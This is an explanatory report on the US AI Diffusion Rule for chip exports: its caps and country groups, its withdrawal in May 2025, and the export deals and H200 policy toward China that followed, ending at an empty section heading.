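# The withdrawal of the Biden AI Diffusion Rule on chip exports, May 2025

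## What the January 2025 rule required

In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued a regulation that would have required a US license to send advanced AI chips almost anywhere in the world. On May 13, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the regulation and would write a different one. The regulation formally remained in place until November 19, 2026, when a new rule on remote access to chips repealed most of it and, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), restored earlier license requirements.

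### Chip controls before 2025

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the US Commerce Department, writes and enforces export controls. Its Export Administration Regulations (EAR) list goods, software and technology and specify which destinations require a license for each. A license permits a particular transaction. The exporter describes the item, quantity, buyer and intended use, and officials approve or refuse. The regulations usually specify in advance how officials will treat an application. Under a "presumption of approval" they normally grant the license, and under a "presumption of denial" they normally refuse it. BIS can also write a license exception, a standing permission for anyone who meets its conditions. The EAR also cover shipments from one foreign country to another and many foreign-made goods that depend on US technology. This matters for AI chips because American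 firms design most of the leading ones and factories in Taiwan make them.

BIS introduced its first broad controls on high-end chips in October 2022. They targeted China's ability to buy or make such chips with military applications, according to BIS's *Commerce Implements New Export Controls on Advanced Computing and Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2022). BIS widened the controls a year later, as its *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023) describes. It added a limit on performance density, roughly a chip's computing power for its size, to keep designers from working around the existing performance threshold. It also extended the presumption of denial from China to all 22 countries under a US arms embargo, and to Macau. Companies with headquarters or parents in those places needed a license wherever they took delivery. BIS also required licenses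 for a further group of countries, with a presumption of approval, because it had seen reports of chips passing through them to restricted buyers.

That further group included the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Most of the world could still import freely, so a data center operator in Malaysia with no Chinese parent could buy as many Nvidia chips as it could pay for. Problems with the 2023 controls explain much of what the Biden administration did next. According to the Carnegie Endowment's *With Its Latest Rule, the U.S. Tries to Govern AI's Global Spread* (2025), officials worried that Chinese institutions were renting chips in foreign data centers, or using shell companies to build data centers in countries that could still import. Case-by-case licensing was also slow. The Emirati technology company G42, for example, got its chips only after months of talks, in which it sold its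 stakes in Chinese firms, removed its Huawei equipment and took on Microsoft as a partner. Washington was pleased with the result but could hardly negotiate this way for every country and every deal.

### The aims of the rule

The January 2025 "Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion" (the AI Diffusion Rule) was an attempt to replace such bargaining with general terms. In BIS's press release, *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan said the rule's purpose was to keep the infrastructure for training the most advanced AI in the United States and closely allied countries while American AI spread elsewhere. He also cited circumvention of the existing controls by restricted buyers. Foreign companies and governments that accepted security conditions would receive large numbers of chips.

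The official preamble, reproduced in FR Tracker's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), justifies the rule by what future models might do. It cites US intelligence assessments that AI could help non-experts develop weapons of mass destruction, support offensive cyber operations and assist mass surveillance. By this reasoning, the location of computing power matters even if no chips reach China, because whoever hosts the largest clusters can train the most capable models.

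The rule's caps were a cruder measure against diversion, the passing on of legally exported chips to a buyer who could not have received them directly. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, interprets the caps as a response to the fact that inspectors cannot follow every server. On this reading, having fewer surplus chips in loosely supervised countries would leave fewer available to smuggle.

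### Country groups and caps

The rule's text, available in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), requires a license for exports of the most powerful chips, and of computers containing them, "to or within any destination worldwide". Exceptions and review policies then divided the world into three groups.

Exports to eighteen allies needed no license in most cases: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. A new license exception covered these exports if the buyer, its headquarters and its ultimate parent were all in these countries or the United States. A Swiss company could not avoid the limit on Switzerland by putting its servers in Germany. The buyer also had to certify that it would get BIS's approval before passing the chips to companies from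 outside the group or renting them to such companies to train the most advanced models.

The rule changed little for Macau and for countries under a US arms embargo (Country Group D:5), including China, Russia, Iran and North Korea. License applications to export chips to these places still faced a presumption of denial, as did applications to export to their companies abroad.

All other countries fell into a middle group, which numbered around 120 by the count in Digital Policy Alert's *Issued Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Export*. The group included India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, Poland and the Gulf states, and its membership drew immediate objections. Each country received the same allocation of computing power for 2025 to 2027, whatever its size. BIS would presume approval of license applications until a country reached its allocation and would refuse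 them afterwards. A government that gave Washington assurances could have its allocation raised by up to 100 percent. But the research firm Rhodium Group's *Silent Saboteurs Loaded Assumptions in US AI Policy* (2025) points out that the rule contained no path from the middle group to the group of allies.

The allocation was 790 million units of total processing performance (TPP) per country. TPP, the regulations' measure of a chip's computing power, is the number of operations the chip can perform per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, the standard AI chip when BIS drafted the rule, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, which gives it a TPP of about 15,800. (The result is the same for 8-bit numbers, which it processes twice as fast.) Each country's allocation therefore covered about 50,000 H100s. CSIS,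 using a slightly more exact TPP, calculates 49,901 and estimates their cost at about $1.25 billion. Weaker chips such as Nvidia's H20 fell below the control threshold and did not count toward the allocation.

Because the cap was in TPP, it covered fewer chips of each new generation. CSIS calculated that the same allocation would cover about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips or 13,000 of its GB300s. The computing power was the same either way, so a country trying to keep its share of a fast-growing world total would have fallen behind. BIS promised to review allocations for later years annually but published no figures beyond 2027.

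A low-volume exception let each recipient outside the arms-embargoed group receive up to 26,900,000 TPP of chips per calendar year without a license, or about 1,700 H100s at 15,800 TPP each. The limit applied to the chips' ultimate owner across all its suppliers, so a company could not get more by ordering through subsidiaries or from several sellers. The exporter had to collect a certificate from the recipient, send BIS a copy, and give notice before any shipment of 3,200,000 TPP, about 200 H100s. These purchases did not count toward the country's allocation. Another exception covered chips moving through factories and warehouses, to keep supply chains running.

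The rule eased controls in some respects for parts of the Middle East and Central Asia. Buyers there had needed a license for any controlled chip since 2023, but according to CSIS, they could now get modest numbers without one. The new restrictions fell on countries like Malaysia that had faced none before.

### Validated end users

Anyone planning a large data center in the middle group of countries would have looked to the validated end user program. Under this program, BIS approves an operator in advance so that suppliers can ship to it without a license for each order. BIS had opened the program to data centers in October 2024, and the AI Diffusion Rule split it in two.

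Companies from the United States and the 18 allies could apply for *universal* status, a single approval for data centers anywhere outside the arms-embargoed countries and Macau. In return, they could place no more than 25 percent of their total AI computing power outside the United States and the allies, and no more than 7 percent in any one of those other countries. American companies also had to keep at least half of their total at home. An American cloud company with the equivalent of a million H100s would have had to keep at least 500,000 in the United States and could have placed up to 250,000 in the middle group, with at most 70,000 in any one country. That was more than the 50,000 a whole country could import under ordinary licenses, and chips belonging to validated end users did not count against the country's allocation. The arrangement made large American cloud companies the main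 suppliers of computing power to most of the world.

It is less clear how much the percentage limits would have constrained companies. CSIS, using data from the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that more than half of the world's AI data center capacity was already in the United States, and more than three quarters was in the United States and the allied group combined. The limits therefore roughly matched the existing distribution for the industry as a whole, but a company with big plans in one middle-group country could still have reached the 7 percent limit.

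*National* status was open to companies from anywhere except the arms-embargoed countries and Macau, and was valid for one country at a time. These companies had a separate ceiling, which rose every quarter from 633,000,000 TPP in early 2025 to 5,064,000,000 in 2027. The text is slightly inconsistent about what their governments had to do. Under one paragraph, assurances between governments "may be sought" before approval, but the guidelines make an arrangement with the US government a condition of eligibility. The table compares the ceiling with the other limits, converting TPP to chips at 15,800 TPP per chip.

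| Route for buyers in the middle group | Limit in TPP | Approximate number of H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Low-volume exception, per recipient per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licenses, per country, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Ordinary licenses, with government assurances | up to 1,580 million | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, per company and country, end of 2025 | 1,582.5 million | 100,000 |
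| The same, end of 2026 | 4,272.75 million | 270,000 |
| The same, 2027 | 5,064 million | 320,000 |

Approval of either kind came with many security conditions. Data centers had to meet FedRAMP High, the strictest of the US government's standards for commercial cloud services, and an accredited outside assessor had to attest to this every year. Server areas could have no windows. Sites needed either guards patrolling around the clock or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. Operators had to stop depending on advanced chips and networking equipment from Chinese companies, vet their staff for ties to the Chinese government, and report every six months how many chips they had and where. An applicant for national status also had to show it could prove its chips had not left the country, for example by measuring how long signals took to travel between the chips and nearby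 secure servers.

### Model weights

The rule also contained the first US export control on AI model weights, the learned numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model without repeating the training, so guarding chips would protect little if the weights were lost. According to the law firm Perkins Coie, BIS used the amount of computation in training as a rough measure of a model's capability and set the threshold at 10^26 operations. Carnegie Endowment reported that no existing model met the threshold when the rule came out.

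Sending the weights of a model above that threshold abroad required a license, with a presumption of denial for recipients from outside the United States and the 18 allies. Under a license exception, companies from those countries could transfer weights among themselves and to their own secure facilities in the middle group. The control also applied to weights that a foreign company produced abroad on chips made with US technology. It did not cover models with published weights, or closed models less capable than the best published one, so the effective threshold would rise as open models improved.

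Validated end users also needed BIS's authorization to train a model above the threshold in a middle-group country, or to rent computing power to a company from such a country so that it could train one. The rule did not restrict running finished models in those countries or selling access to them over the internet.

CSIS says the rule was meant to keep the middle group at least a generation behind the frontier. The country cap could not have achieved that by itself. 50,000 H100s running at 40 percent of their rated speed, a plausible figure for a large training run, would complete 10^26 operations in about two months, so a country that pooled its whole allocation in one cluster could have reached the threshold. The rule therefore relied heavily on its restrictions on training and on model weights, and on the likelihood that a country's chips would go to many separate buyers.

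### Dates and legal form

BIS issued these requirements as an interim final rule, which takes legal effect while the agency is still collecting public comments. The rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and appeared in the Federal Register, the government's official journal, on January 15. Companies did not have to comply until May 15, 2025, which was also the deadline for comments. They had until January 15, 2026, to meet the conditions on data center security, AI-specific cybersecurity and staff vetting. Shipments already on their way on May 15 could proceed under the old terms if they arrived by June 16. BIS said the delay gave companies time to study the rule and comment on it. The Federal Register lists 67 comments (BIS 2025).

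Parts of the rule took effect immediately. Companies could use the new license exceptions and authorizations as soon as the rule was published, according to BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, and chips licensed from January 13 onward counted toward each country's allocation.

Donald Trump took office on January 20, a week after the rule came into effect. His officials could decline to enforce it, but to remove it from the Export Administration Regulations they would have to publish another document in the Federal Register. They had 115 days before companies had to comply.

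## The objections to the rule and its withdrawal in May 2025

Oracle began attacking the AI Diffusion Rule before BIS had published it. On January 5, 2025, the company's executive vice president, Ken Glueck (2025), predicted in *Export Control Diffusion Confusion* that the draft rule would do the American technology industry more damage than almost any regulation before it. By the end of April, Nvidia, Microsoft, the European Commission and a group of Republicans in Congress had objected too. The most common complaint was that the rule would help China.

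### Chinese competition

Critics argued that a country at its cap would buy chips from someone else. Glueck wrote that under the draft, American companies would lose 80 percent of the worldwide chip market, to China's benefit. That figure is hard to accept, because the rule left sales to the 18 allies mostly free of license requirements and only limited sales to most other countries.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, made a more careful version of the argument in Microsoft's *The Trump administration can avoid a strategic misstep*, written after the Paris AI summit of February 2025. Customers choose a cloud supplier partly on whether it will be able to sell them more computing power later, so an American company can lose a contract because of a cap that the customer's country has not yet reached. Smith called the rule a "gift" to China's AI sector and compared the danger to the rise of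 Chinese companies in 5G telecommunications. Two Republican members of the House, Rich McCormick and Scott Franklin, made the same comparison in a letter to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, published by the Office of Representative McCormick (2025). Seven Republican senators had already written to Lutnick. Their letter, reproduced in the Office of Senator Roger Wicker's *Wicker, Colleagues Send Letter Calling for Reform to Biden AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), adds that companies in the middle group might develop their own technology outside American export controls.

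Defenders replied that few buyers would reach the caps. Most data centers hold far fewer than 50,000 advanced chips, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *The Trump Administration May Be About to Repeal the AI Diffusion Rule* (2025), so the allocation would have covered much of the commercial demand in most countries. The article makes an exception for India, which would probably have reached its cap quickly.

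Critics who made this objection also assumed that China had chips to sell. The evidence from spring 2025 is mixed, but most of it counts against them. In their favor, Kirkland & Ellis' *BIS Rescission of the Biden Administration's AI Diffusion Framework* mentions press reports that Huawei was delivering clusters of AI chips to customers and claiming that they beat comparable Nvidia products on total computing power and memory. But a cluster can have higher totals because it contains more chips, so the claim is little evidence of how many Huawei could spare for export. China's leader, Xi Jinping, told a Politburo session in April 2025 that the country was short of "key core technologies" in AI, as Chhabra (2025), a former Biden White House official, later noted in Senate testimony.

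On May 19, a Malaysian deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, said that a national AI program would run on Huawei's Ascend chips, which would have been their first deployment outside China. David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, cited the speech the next day as a reason for having dropped the rule. But Teo's office retracted the remarks, and Huawei told Lim (2025), in *The U.S. is targeting Huawei's AI chips*, that it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia. If even the first foreign deployment fell through, China could not have supplied the middle group in 2025. The critics may still have been right about later years, but Oracle, Microsoft and the senators gave no estimate of how many chips China could export.

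### The ranking of partners

Two members of the European Commission objected on the day the rule came out. Their *Joint Statement by Executive Vice-President Henna Virkkunen and Commissioner Maroš Šefčovič* said that the European Union was "an economic opportunity for the US, not a security risk". The 18 allies included ten EU countries but not the other 17, among them Poland, Austria, Greece and Portugal. The European Parliament's *US export controls of AI chips* (2025) records members' complaint that this division challenged the single market, within which goods normally move freely. A company in Germany could have imported chips without a license but would have needed American approval to pass them on to a company in Poland.

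DIGITALEUROPE (2025), an industry association, objected that the rule also divided NATO allies. In Poland, the foreign affairs institute PISM worried about the country's digital strategy for 2035. Its *U.S. Imposes Export Restrictions on Advanced Integrated Circuits* warns that middle-group countries might have to import the most advanced AI models. Smith, who had just been in Warsaw to announce a $700 million data center expansion with Prime Minister Donald Tusk, asked why the United States was pressing Europe to buy American goods while rationing chips. India and Israel also complained. The senators singled out Israel, which they said the Biden administration had "inexplicably excluded" from the top group.

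Defenders of the rule largely conceded the point. The Carnegie Endowment article recommends adding Israel, Switzerland, Iceland and the whole EU to the favored group, on the ground that they posed little risk of smuggling. It also proposes a larger allocation for India and an explicit way for other countries to earn promotion. These changes would have answered most of the diplomatic complaints without changing the rule's structure.

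Microsoft also wanted less than full repeal. Smith asked the administration to abolish the caps but keep the security standards for data centers and the restrictions on who could use them. Microsoft planned to spend $80 billion on AI infrastructure that year, more than half of it in the United States, so the requirement to keep half of its computing power at home was unlikely to trouble it. The limit of 7 percent in any one middle-group country was more likely to be a problem. The Carnegie article agrees that this limit did little for security and should go, but it would keep an overall limit on what American cloud companies could build outside the United States and its allies.

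### Complexity and timing

Nvidia's vice president for government affairs, Ned Finkle, called the rule a "200+ page regulatory morass" and said officials had drafted it in secret. The rule took up 41 pages in the small type of the Federal Register. Glueck complained about its acronyms, listing eight, and about security standards that the US government had designed for its own sensitive data and that most commercial data centers did not meet. He also asked whether replacing old chips with new ones would count toward a country's cap, and how the rule would treat a bank that runs a cloud company's equipment in its own building.

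The senators called it a "rushed midnight rule", a term for regulations that an administration issues in its last weeks. They argued that it would be hard for companies to comply with and even harder for the government to enforce. The timing was a weakness, since the people who had designed this elaborate system would not be there to run it. The complaint about consultation is only partly fair. Glueck wrote that there was no comment period and that companies would have 60 days to prepare. The published version gave them 120 days and invited comments during that time, although BIS had already made the rule law.

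The best reply to the charge of complexity is that a simpler policy that requires licenses but sets no general terms leaves officials to judge every large order separately. According to the Carnegie article, the Departments of Commerce, Defense, Energy and State can each vote to refuse an application or attach conditions to it, and a dispute can in theory go all the way to the president. Handling thousands of applications this way could stop exports by accident.

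Controlling only the countries where smuggling has already appeared is also simpler, but smugglers can move to unrestricted countries. After the 2023 restrictions on the Middle East and Central Asia, smuggling appeared in Southeast Asia. If Washington restricted Malaysia and Thailand next, smuggling might shift to India or Latin America. A worldwide license requirement leaves no country unrestricted. This is a strong argument for the rule's basic design, though it does not justify all of the rule's percentage limits and reporting duties.

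### The case for a stricter rule

Some supporters thought the rule was too lenient. The AI company Anthropic told the Commerce Department on April 29 that it "strongly supports" the rule, which it considered essential to competing with China and stopping chip smuggling. In its *Comment on the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), Anthropic asked the administration to keep and strengthen the rule.

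One objection was to the low-volume exception, which let each buyer purchase up to about 1,700 H100s a year. Gadget Review's *AI Chip Security Gap* values a purchase of that size at about $40 million. The Carnegie article also criticizes the exception, because a smuggler could set up several shell companies and buy the maximum through each. The rule counted purchases by ultimate owner, so the smuggler would have had to hide who owned the companies. But thirty undetected shells could have bought 51,000 chips in a year, slightly more than a country's allocation for three years. The article suggests lowering the limit to 300 and doubling it annually for three years, to 2,400.

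McKay reports in *Anthropic Backs US AI Chip Export Controls* that Anthropic also supported the rule because it would keep data center construction in the United States. Nvidia replied that America "cannot manipulate regulators to capture victory in AI", according to PYMNTS's *Nvidia Accuses Anthropic of Spinning 'Tall Tales' About Chip Restrictions*. Both companies had money at stake, because Nvidia sells the chips and Anthropic competes with foreign developers for them.

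The dispute was over whether export controls can "create a U.S.-led global artificial intelligence ecosystem", a question from the subtitle of *Understanding the Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, a paper by Lennart Heim of the research organization RAND (Heim, 2025). Supporters of the rule thought they could, believing that foreign buyers wanted American chips badly enough to accept American security conditions. Oracle and Nvidia thought the conditions would drive those buyers away.

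### The announcement of May 13

The senators sent their letter on Friday, April 11, and its contents became public the following Monday, according to the Deccan Herald's *US Republican senators ask Trump administration to reject Biden's AI chip rule* (2025). By early May, the administration was rewriting the rule, according to news reports. On May 7, Senator Pete Ricketts, who had led the letter, welcomed a plan to rescind the rule (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2025).

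It was much less clear what would replace the rule. The Carnegie article, published on May 8, describes an administration split into factions that might keep some version of the country groups or replace them with separate agreements with each government. With separate agreements, Washington could trade access to chips for lower tariffs, higher military spending or a break with Chinese suppliers. The article warns that the United States might give away a strategic technology for concessions as minor as larger soybean purchases. In the short term, it predicts full repeal, retention of the older controls and perhaps new ones on Malaysia and Thailand.

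The decision came on May 13. BIS's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) gave two reasons: the rule would have "stifled American innovation" by burdening companies with new requirements, and damaged relations with dozens of countries by "downgrading them to second-tier status". The second reason fits Poland or Malaysia, which had previously imported chips freely, better than the Gulf states, which had needed licenses since 2023. The department did not mention the danger of losing sales to China, which industry had stressed heavily.

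Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary of commerce in charge of BIS, told BIS enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. He promised a "bold, inclusive strategy" for sharing American AI technology with trusted countries while denying it to adversaries. BIS said it would publish a regulation to formalize the rescission and issue a replacement "in the future". It gave no date for either and did not say what the replacement would contain.

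Senators Elizabeth Warren, a Democrat, and Mike Rounds, a Republican, wrote to the administration asking it to keep parts of the old rule in the forthcoming replacement. They wanted to retain the provisions that encouraged companies to train their most advanced models mainly in the United States, along with strict security requirements for data centers abroad.

Accounts of the announcement differ in wording. Akin's *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025), a law firm's summary dated May 13, says that the department "initiated" a rescission, while the press release on BIS's website, also dated May 13, says that it "announced" one. Akin also notes an updated press release on May 16. The difference in wording had no legal effect, because only a document in the Federal Register could amend the regulations and BIS had not published one. The law firm Baker McKenzie therefore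 noted that the Export Administration Regulations "still remain unchanged".

Kessler's order affected only what BIS staff would do about violations. Baker McKenzie concluded that, in practice, companies could probably behave as if the earlier rules had returned. It considered the new control on model weights effectively gone, but Morrison Foerster's *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies* points out that BIS had not specifically addressed that control.

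### Huawei's chips

The controls on China and the other license requirements of 2022 and 2023 stayed in place. The law firm Steptoe saw the withdrawal as a change of strategy, not a broad retreat from AI export controls. The three guidance documents that BIS issued with the announcement support that reading.

The most contentious, BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025), concerns advanced chips from Chinese companies and names three Huawei models, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D. General Prohibition 10, an existing provision, forbids anyone to buy, sell, use, finance or service an item covered by the EAR if they know that an export violation has occurred or is about to occur in connection with it.

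BIS reasoned that advanced Chinese chips, including Huawei's, probably depend on American design software or on manufacturing equipment derived from American technology, and so probably fall under the EAR even if nobody ships them from the United States. A Chinese designer would then have needed a license to send its design files to a factory, and the factory would have needed one to send back the finished chips. BIS thought these companies had probably broken the rules, so anyone who now used the chips without authorization risked violating them too, with penalties including fines and imprisonment. Buyers could protect themselves by confirming that their supplier had the necessary licenses. BIS made an exception for people who obtain a chip solely to test what it can do.

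The original press statement went further, saying that using Ascend chips "anywhere in the world" violated US export controls, as Bloomberg Law's *US Warns That Using Huawei AI Chip 'Anywhere' Breaks Its Rules* (2025) reported that day. The department later changed this to a warning about "the risks of using" Chinese chips, according to The Japan Times. China had protested by then, and its commerce ministry said that the wording had changed but the substance had not, as CGTN (2025), a Chinese state broadcaster, reported. The ministry's complaint had some merit, because the guidance still addresses companies "in the United States and abroad" and still presumes that the three Huawei chips were made in violation of export controls. However, the department no longer states flatly that every use is illegal.

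On May 21, shortly after agreeing with the United States in Geneva to reduce tariffs, China threatened legal consequences for any organization that helped carry out the American measures. A company in Malaysia or the Gulf that was considering Ascend chips now risked American penalties if it used them and Chinese penalties if it refused them because of the guidance.

Critics had argued that caps would drive customers to Huawei. The administration removed the caps and, on the same day, issued guidance that made buying from Huawei legally risky. Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Chip Guidance Signals Aggressive Enforcement on the Way Law Firms Say* (2025) reports that Akin suggested the aim might be to "exert leverage" over countries negotiating for American chips. If governments could not safely buy from Huawei, they had more reason to accept American security terms. Trump was visiting the Gulf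 that week, with large chip agreements on the agenda.

### Chinese AI models and diversion

A policy statement from BIS (2025) covers Chinese companies that use American chips without buying them, typically by renting time in a foreign data center. An exporter may need a license if it knows that a data center operator will use the chips to train AI models for a company headquartered in China or another arms-embargoed country, and that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. A data center operator may also need a license if it starts using chips it already owns for such work, as may Americans who support the work.

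Renting chips to a Chinese company was not in itself illegal under this statement. Morrison Foerster says a company should first ask whether the chips will train a model for a Chinese customer. If so, it has a warning sign to investigate and must then ask whether it knows of a military or weapons use. Under the EAR, knowledge includes awareness of a high probability of such use, and companies may not avoid knowledge by declining to look. BIS added that it could put foreign companies on the Entity List, its list of parties that need a license to receive American goods, even if they had broken no rule. The press release mentioned both training and inference (running finished models), but the policy statement covers only training.

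The remaining document, BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), lists eleven warning signs that a buyer may be passing chips on. Some are basic, such as a customer that has little online presence or gives a home address for an order far too large for personal use. Others are specific to AI chips, such as a customer that bought none before the October 2022 controls, or a data center that cannot confirm it has enough power and cooling to run what it has ordered. BIS also advised sellers to look more closely at data centers able to run 10 megawatts or more of advanced chips. That is enough for around 7,000 H100s, assuming about 1.4 kilowatts per chip, including its share of server and network equipment.

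In January, Glueck had called worries about diversion "unfounded". BIS under Trump evidently disagreed, since it wrote this guidance in response to "diversion schemes that BIS has identified", but it now relied on sellers to find them. The guidance itself creates no license requirement, although Morrison Foerster notes that BIS could treat a seller's failure to investigate as an aggravating factor in an enforcement case. A seller shipping to India or Poland was expected to check who the customer was, but no longer had to count chips against a national cap.

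## Eighteen months without a replacement rule

The older controls stayed in force after May 2025, but the administration did not replace the country caps with a general rule until November 2026. Until then, it decided the largest sales one country or one company at a time. The text of the AI Diffusion Rule remained in the Export Administration Regulations, but the administration chose not to enforce it. By May 2026, officials were arguing over whether that decision had let Chinese companies buy the best American chips in most of the world.

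### Agreements with the Gulf states

On May 15, 2025, the day the rule would have become binding on companies, Trump was in Abu Dhabi to conclude an AI agreement with the United Arab Emirates. According to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025), the Emiratis promised to invest in, build or finance American data centers at least as large and powerful as their own. They also promised to align their national security regulations more closely with American ones and to prevent diversion.

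The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a planned data center campus of 5 gigawatts, beginning with 1 gigawatt. G42 would build it, American companies would run the data centers, and only large American cloud companies and approved cloud providers could use the computing power. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 5 gigawatts would run about 3.5 million H100s, some seventy times a country's allocation under the AI Diffusion Rule. (Chips belonging to validated American companies would not have counted against that allocation.)

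Neither statement gives a number of chips. The reported figure of 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year comes from two unnamed sources cited in Freifeld's Reuters article, *US close to letting UAE import millions of Nvidia AI chips*. They described a draft agreement that would run at least through 2027 and give a fifth of the chips to G42, with the rest going to American companies such as Microsoft and Oracle. They also said the terms could change, and one reported growing opposition inside the US government. The figure is evidence of what negotiators were discussing that week, but it doesn't show that either government agreed to it.

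The Saudi plans were commercial orders. Nvidia announced on May 13 that Humain, a Saudi AI company, would buy "several hundred thousand" of its processors over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s (SiliconANGLE, 2025). The first shipment alone exceeded the roughly 13,000 that the rule would have allowed a country over three years.

Deliveries took much longer than the announcements suggested. In July 2025 the Emirati plan was in limbo because officials feared that China might get the chips, according to a Wall Street Journal report cited in Semafor's *Trump may not replace Biden-era AI rule* (2025). In September, Microsoft obtained licenses for its own data centers in the UAE. The licenses covered the equivalent of 60,400 of Nvidia's older A100 chips, according to The Nightly's *Nvidia stock climbs as US approves chip sale to the UAE*. That is about 19,000 H100s by TPP. In October, a US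 official said Washington had approved some Nvidia sales after the UAE made concrete plans to invest a matching amount in the United States, but would not disclose either sum, according to The Star's *US clears Nvidia sales to UAE amid AI diplomacy* (2025).

The first public figures for Gulf companies came on November 19, 2025, when the Commerce Department's *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* authorized G42 and Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s. Pietsch (2025), in *Nvidia Chip Sales to G42, Humain Approved by Commerce Department*, confirms that this limit applied to each company separately. Either approval alone was nearly three times a country's allocation under the AI Diffusion Rule. However, the rule would have let companies that qualified as national validated end users buy more, with a ceiling of about 26,000 GB300s at the end of 2025 and about 83,000 in 2027.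 The new approvals were therefore not far out of line with what the old rule could have allowed.

The bigger change was that companies could no longer look up the terms. BIS had published the security conditions for validated end users, including requirements for windows and guards. The November statement mentions "rigorous security and reporting requirements" without listing them, and BIS was still discussing them with the two companies. A firm in Poland or India could not tell from the G42 approval what it would have to do to get its own.

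On May 8, 2026, almost a year after the signing in Abu Dhabi, the Emirati ambassador to Washington announced that the first batch of advanced chips had arrived, according to The National's *UAE receives first shipment of Nvidia's advanced AI chips* (2026).

### Promoting exports

The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 made spreading American AI abroad a policy goal. An executive order issued the same day told the Commerce Department to create an American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies would propose "full-stack" packages of chips, data centers, models, security measures and applications, and the government would use financing and diplomacy to support the packages it selected. But the order did not exempt these packages from export controls, so a group that wanted to sell chips to Saudi Arabia would still need a license.

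Many of these exports therefore still had to go through BIS, which remained a bottleneck. Bloomberg's *Trump's AI Chip Export Push Stymied by Bureaucratic Bottleneck* (2026) reported in April that licensing delays, departing staff and a lack of policy direction at the bureau were putting the export push at risk. Defenders of the AI Diffusion Rule had warned in 2025 of such a bottleneck.

### H200 chips for China

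Policy toward China loosened by the same method. The Biden administration had allowed sales of the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip. Trump's officials restricted these sales in the spring of 2025, then assured Nvidia that summer that they would approve them. In August the administration agreed to let Nvidia and its competitor AMD resume sales to China in return for 15 percent of the revenue. Trump had first asked for 20 percent, according to Bauerle Danzman's *A Strategy of Extraction* (2026).

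In December Trump went further and decided to allow sales of the H200, which has about the same processing power as the H100 but more and faster memory. A person familiar with the deliberations told Bloomberg that Trump saw less risk in the sale because Huawei already offered AI systems with comparable performance (*Trump's Nvidia H200 Reprieve Spurred by Huawei's AI Gains*, 2025).

This decision did become a regulation. BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), in force from January 15, 2026, replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for certain exports to China and Macau. A chip qualifies if its TPP is below 21,000, its total memory bandwidth (how fast it can move data to and from memory) is below 6,500 gigabytes per second, and it was already on sale in the United States. The H200, with a TPP of about 15,800, qualifies, but Nvidia's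 B200, at about 36,000, does not.

The exporter must certify that American customers will not wait longer for their chips and that production for China will not take factory capacity from them. Total shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed 50 percent of the number shipped to customers for use in the United States. For every million H200s that American customers received, China and Macau could together receive at most 500,000, which is ten times what the AI Diffusion Rule would have allotted to Poland under ordinary licenses for three years. BIS could still refuse any application within the cap.

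The buyer must also screen its own customers, and the application must list any remote users who are based in China or seven other places, including Russia, Iran and North Korea, or owned by companies based there. An independent American laboratory must test a sample from each shipment in the United States. Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that the administration raised tariffs on chips in the same performance range at the same time. The testing requirement means that chips made in Taiwan would have to enter the United States, where they could be taxed, before going on to China.

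In March 2026 officials were considering a further limit of 75,000 H200s per Chinese company, according to Bloomberg's *US Mulls Capping Nvidia H200 Sales at 75,000 per Chinese Buyer* (2026). Even under that limit, a single Chinese company could have bought 50% more computing power than the old allocation for an entire middle-group country.

The new policy covered only exports from the United States to buyers in China or Macau. BIS kept the presumption of denial for Chinese companies' subsidiaries elsewhere, such as in Singapore. A Chinese company therefore had a better chance of getting H200s at home than abroad, which is odd if the purpose of the controls is to keep computing power out of China. The sentence that preserved the stricter treatment abroad became important four months later, when people began to ask whether Chinese subsidiaries still needed licenses.

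### Drafts of a replacement

In May 2025, the administration promised a new general rule. By late July it was debating whether to write one, two industry sources told Semafor. Having no general rule would leave Trump more room to bargain in trade talks with China.

Officials did draft rules. In the summer of 2025, press reports described a draft that would have restricted chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand. Later reports described wider drafts in early 2026 and a narrower one that August. None took effect before November 2026, when BIS imposed license requirements on Malaysia, Thailand and other countries. In the June 2026 Bloomberg report *Trump officials worry US loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwell chips*, Hawkins says BIS had by then twice drafted rules that would have prevented the confusion described below.

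### How the ultimate-parent test came into doubt

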